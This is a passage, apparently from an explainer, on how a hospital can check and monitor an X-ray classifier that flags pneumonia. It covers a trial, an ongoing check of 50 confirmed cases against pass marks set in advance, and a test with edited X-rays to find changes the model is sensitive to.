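| Patients benefit | A randomised trial of reading flagged X-rays first | Patients with pneumonia get treatment sooner, and other urgent patients wait no longer | More missed pneumonias, or harmful delays for other patients |
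| It stays as good | A check of the last 50 confirmed cases, repeated as they accumulate | At least 40 flagged | Fewer than 35 flagged |

The hospital should write down the pass marks before it sees any results, because people who choose them afterwards can usually find some that the model meets. If a result falls between the pass mark and the stopping point, the hospital should test more cases. In the last row, a model that still finds 85% of pneumonias would find fewer than 35 in less than one check in 100, while a model that had dropped to 60% would do so in about nine checks out of ten.

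The test with edited X-rays is useful even if the trial goes well, because it helps the hospital predict which later changes are dangerous. If swapping the marker changed many of the classifier's answers, for instance, the hospital would know to switch it off before radiographers started using a new style of marker. Radiologists would then go back to reading the X-rays in their usual order, so the hospital should first make sure that enough of them are on duty.
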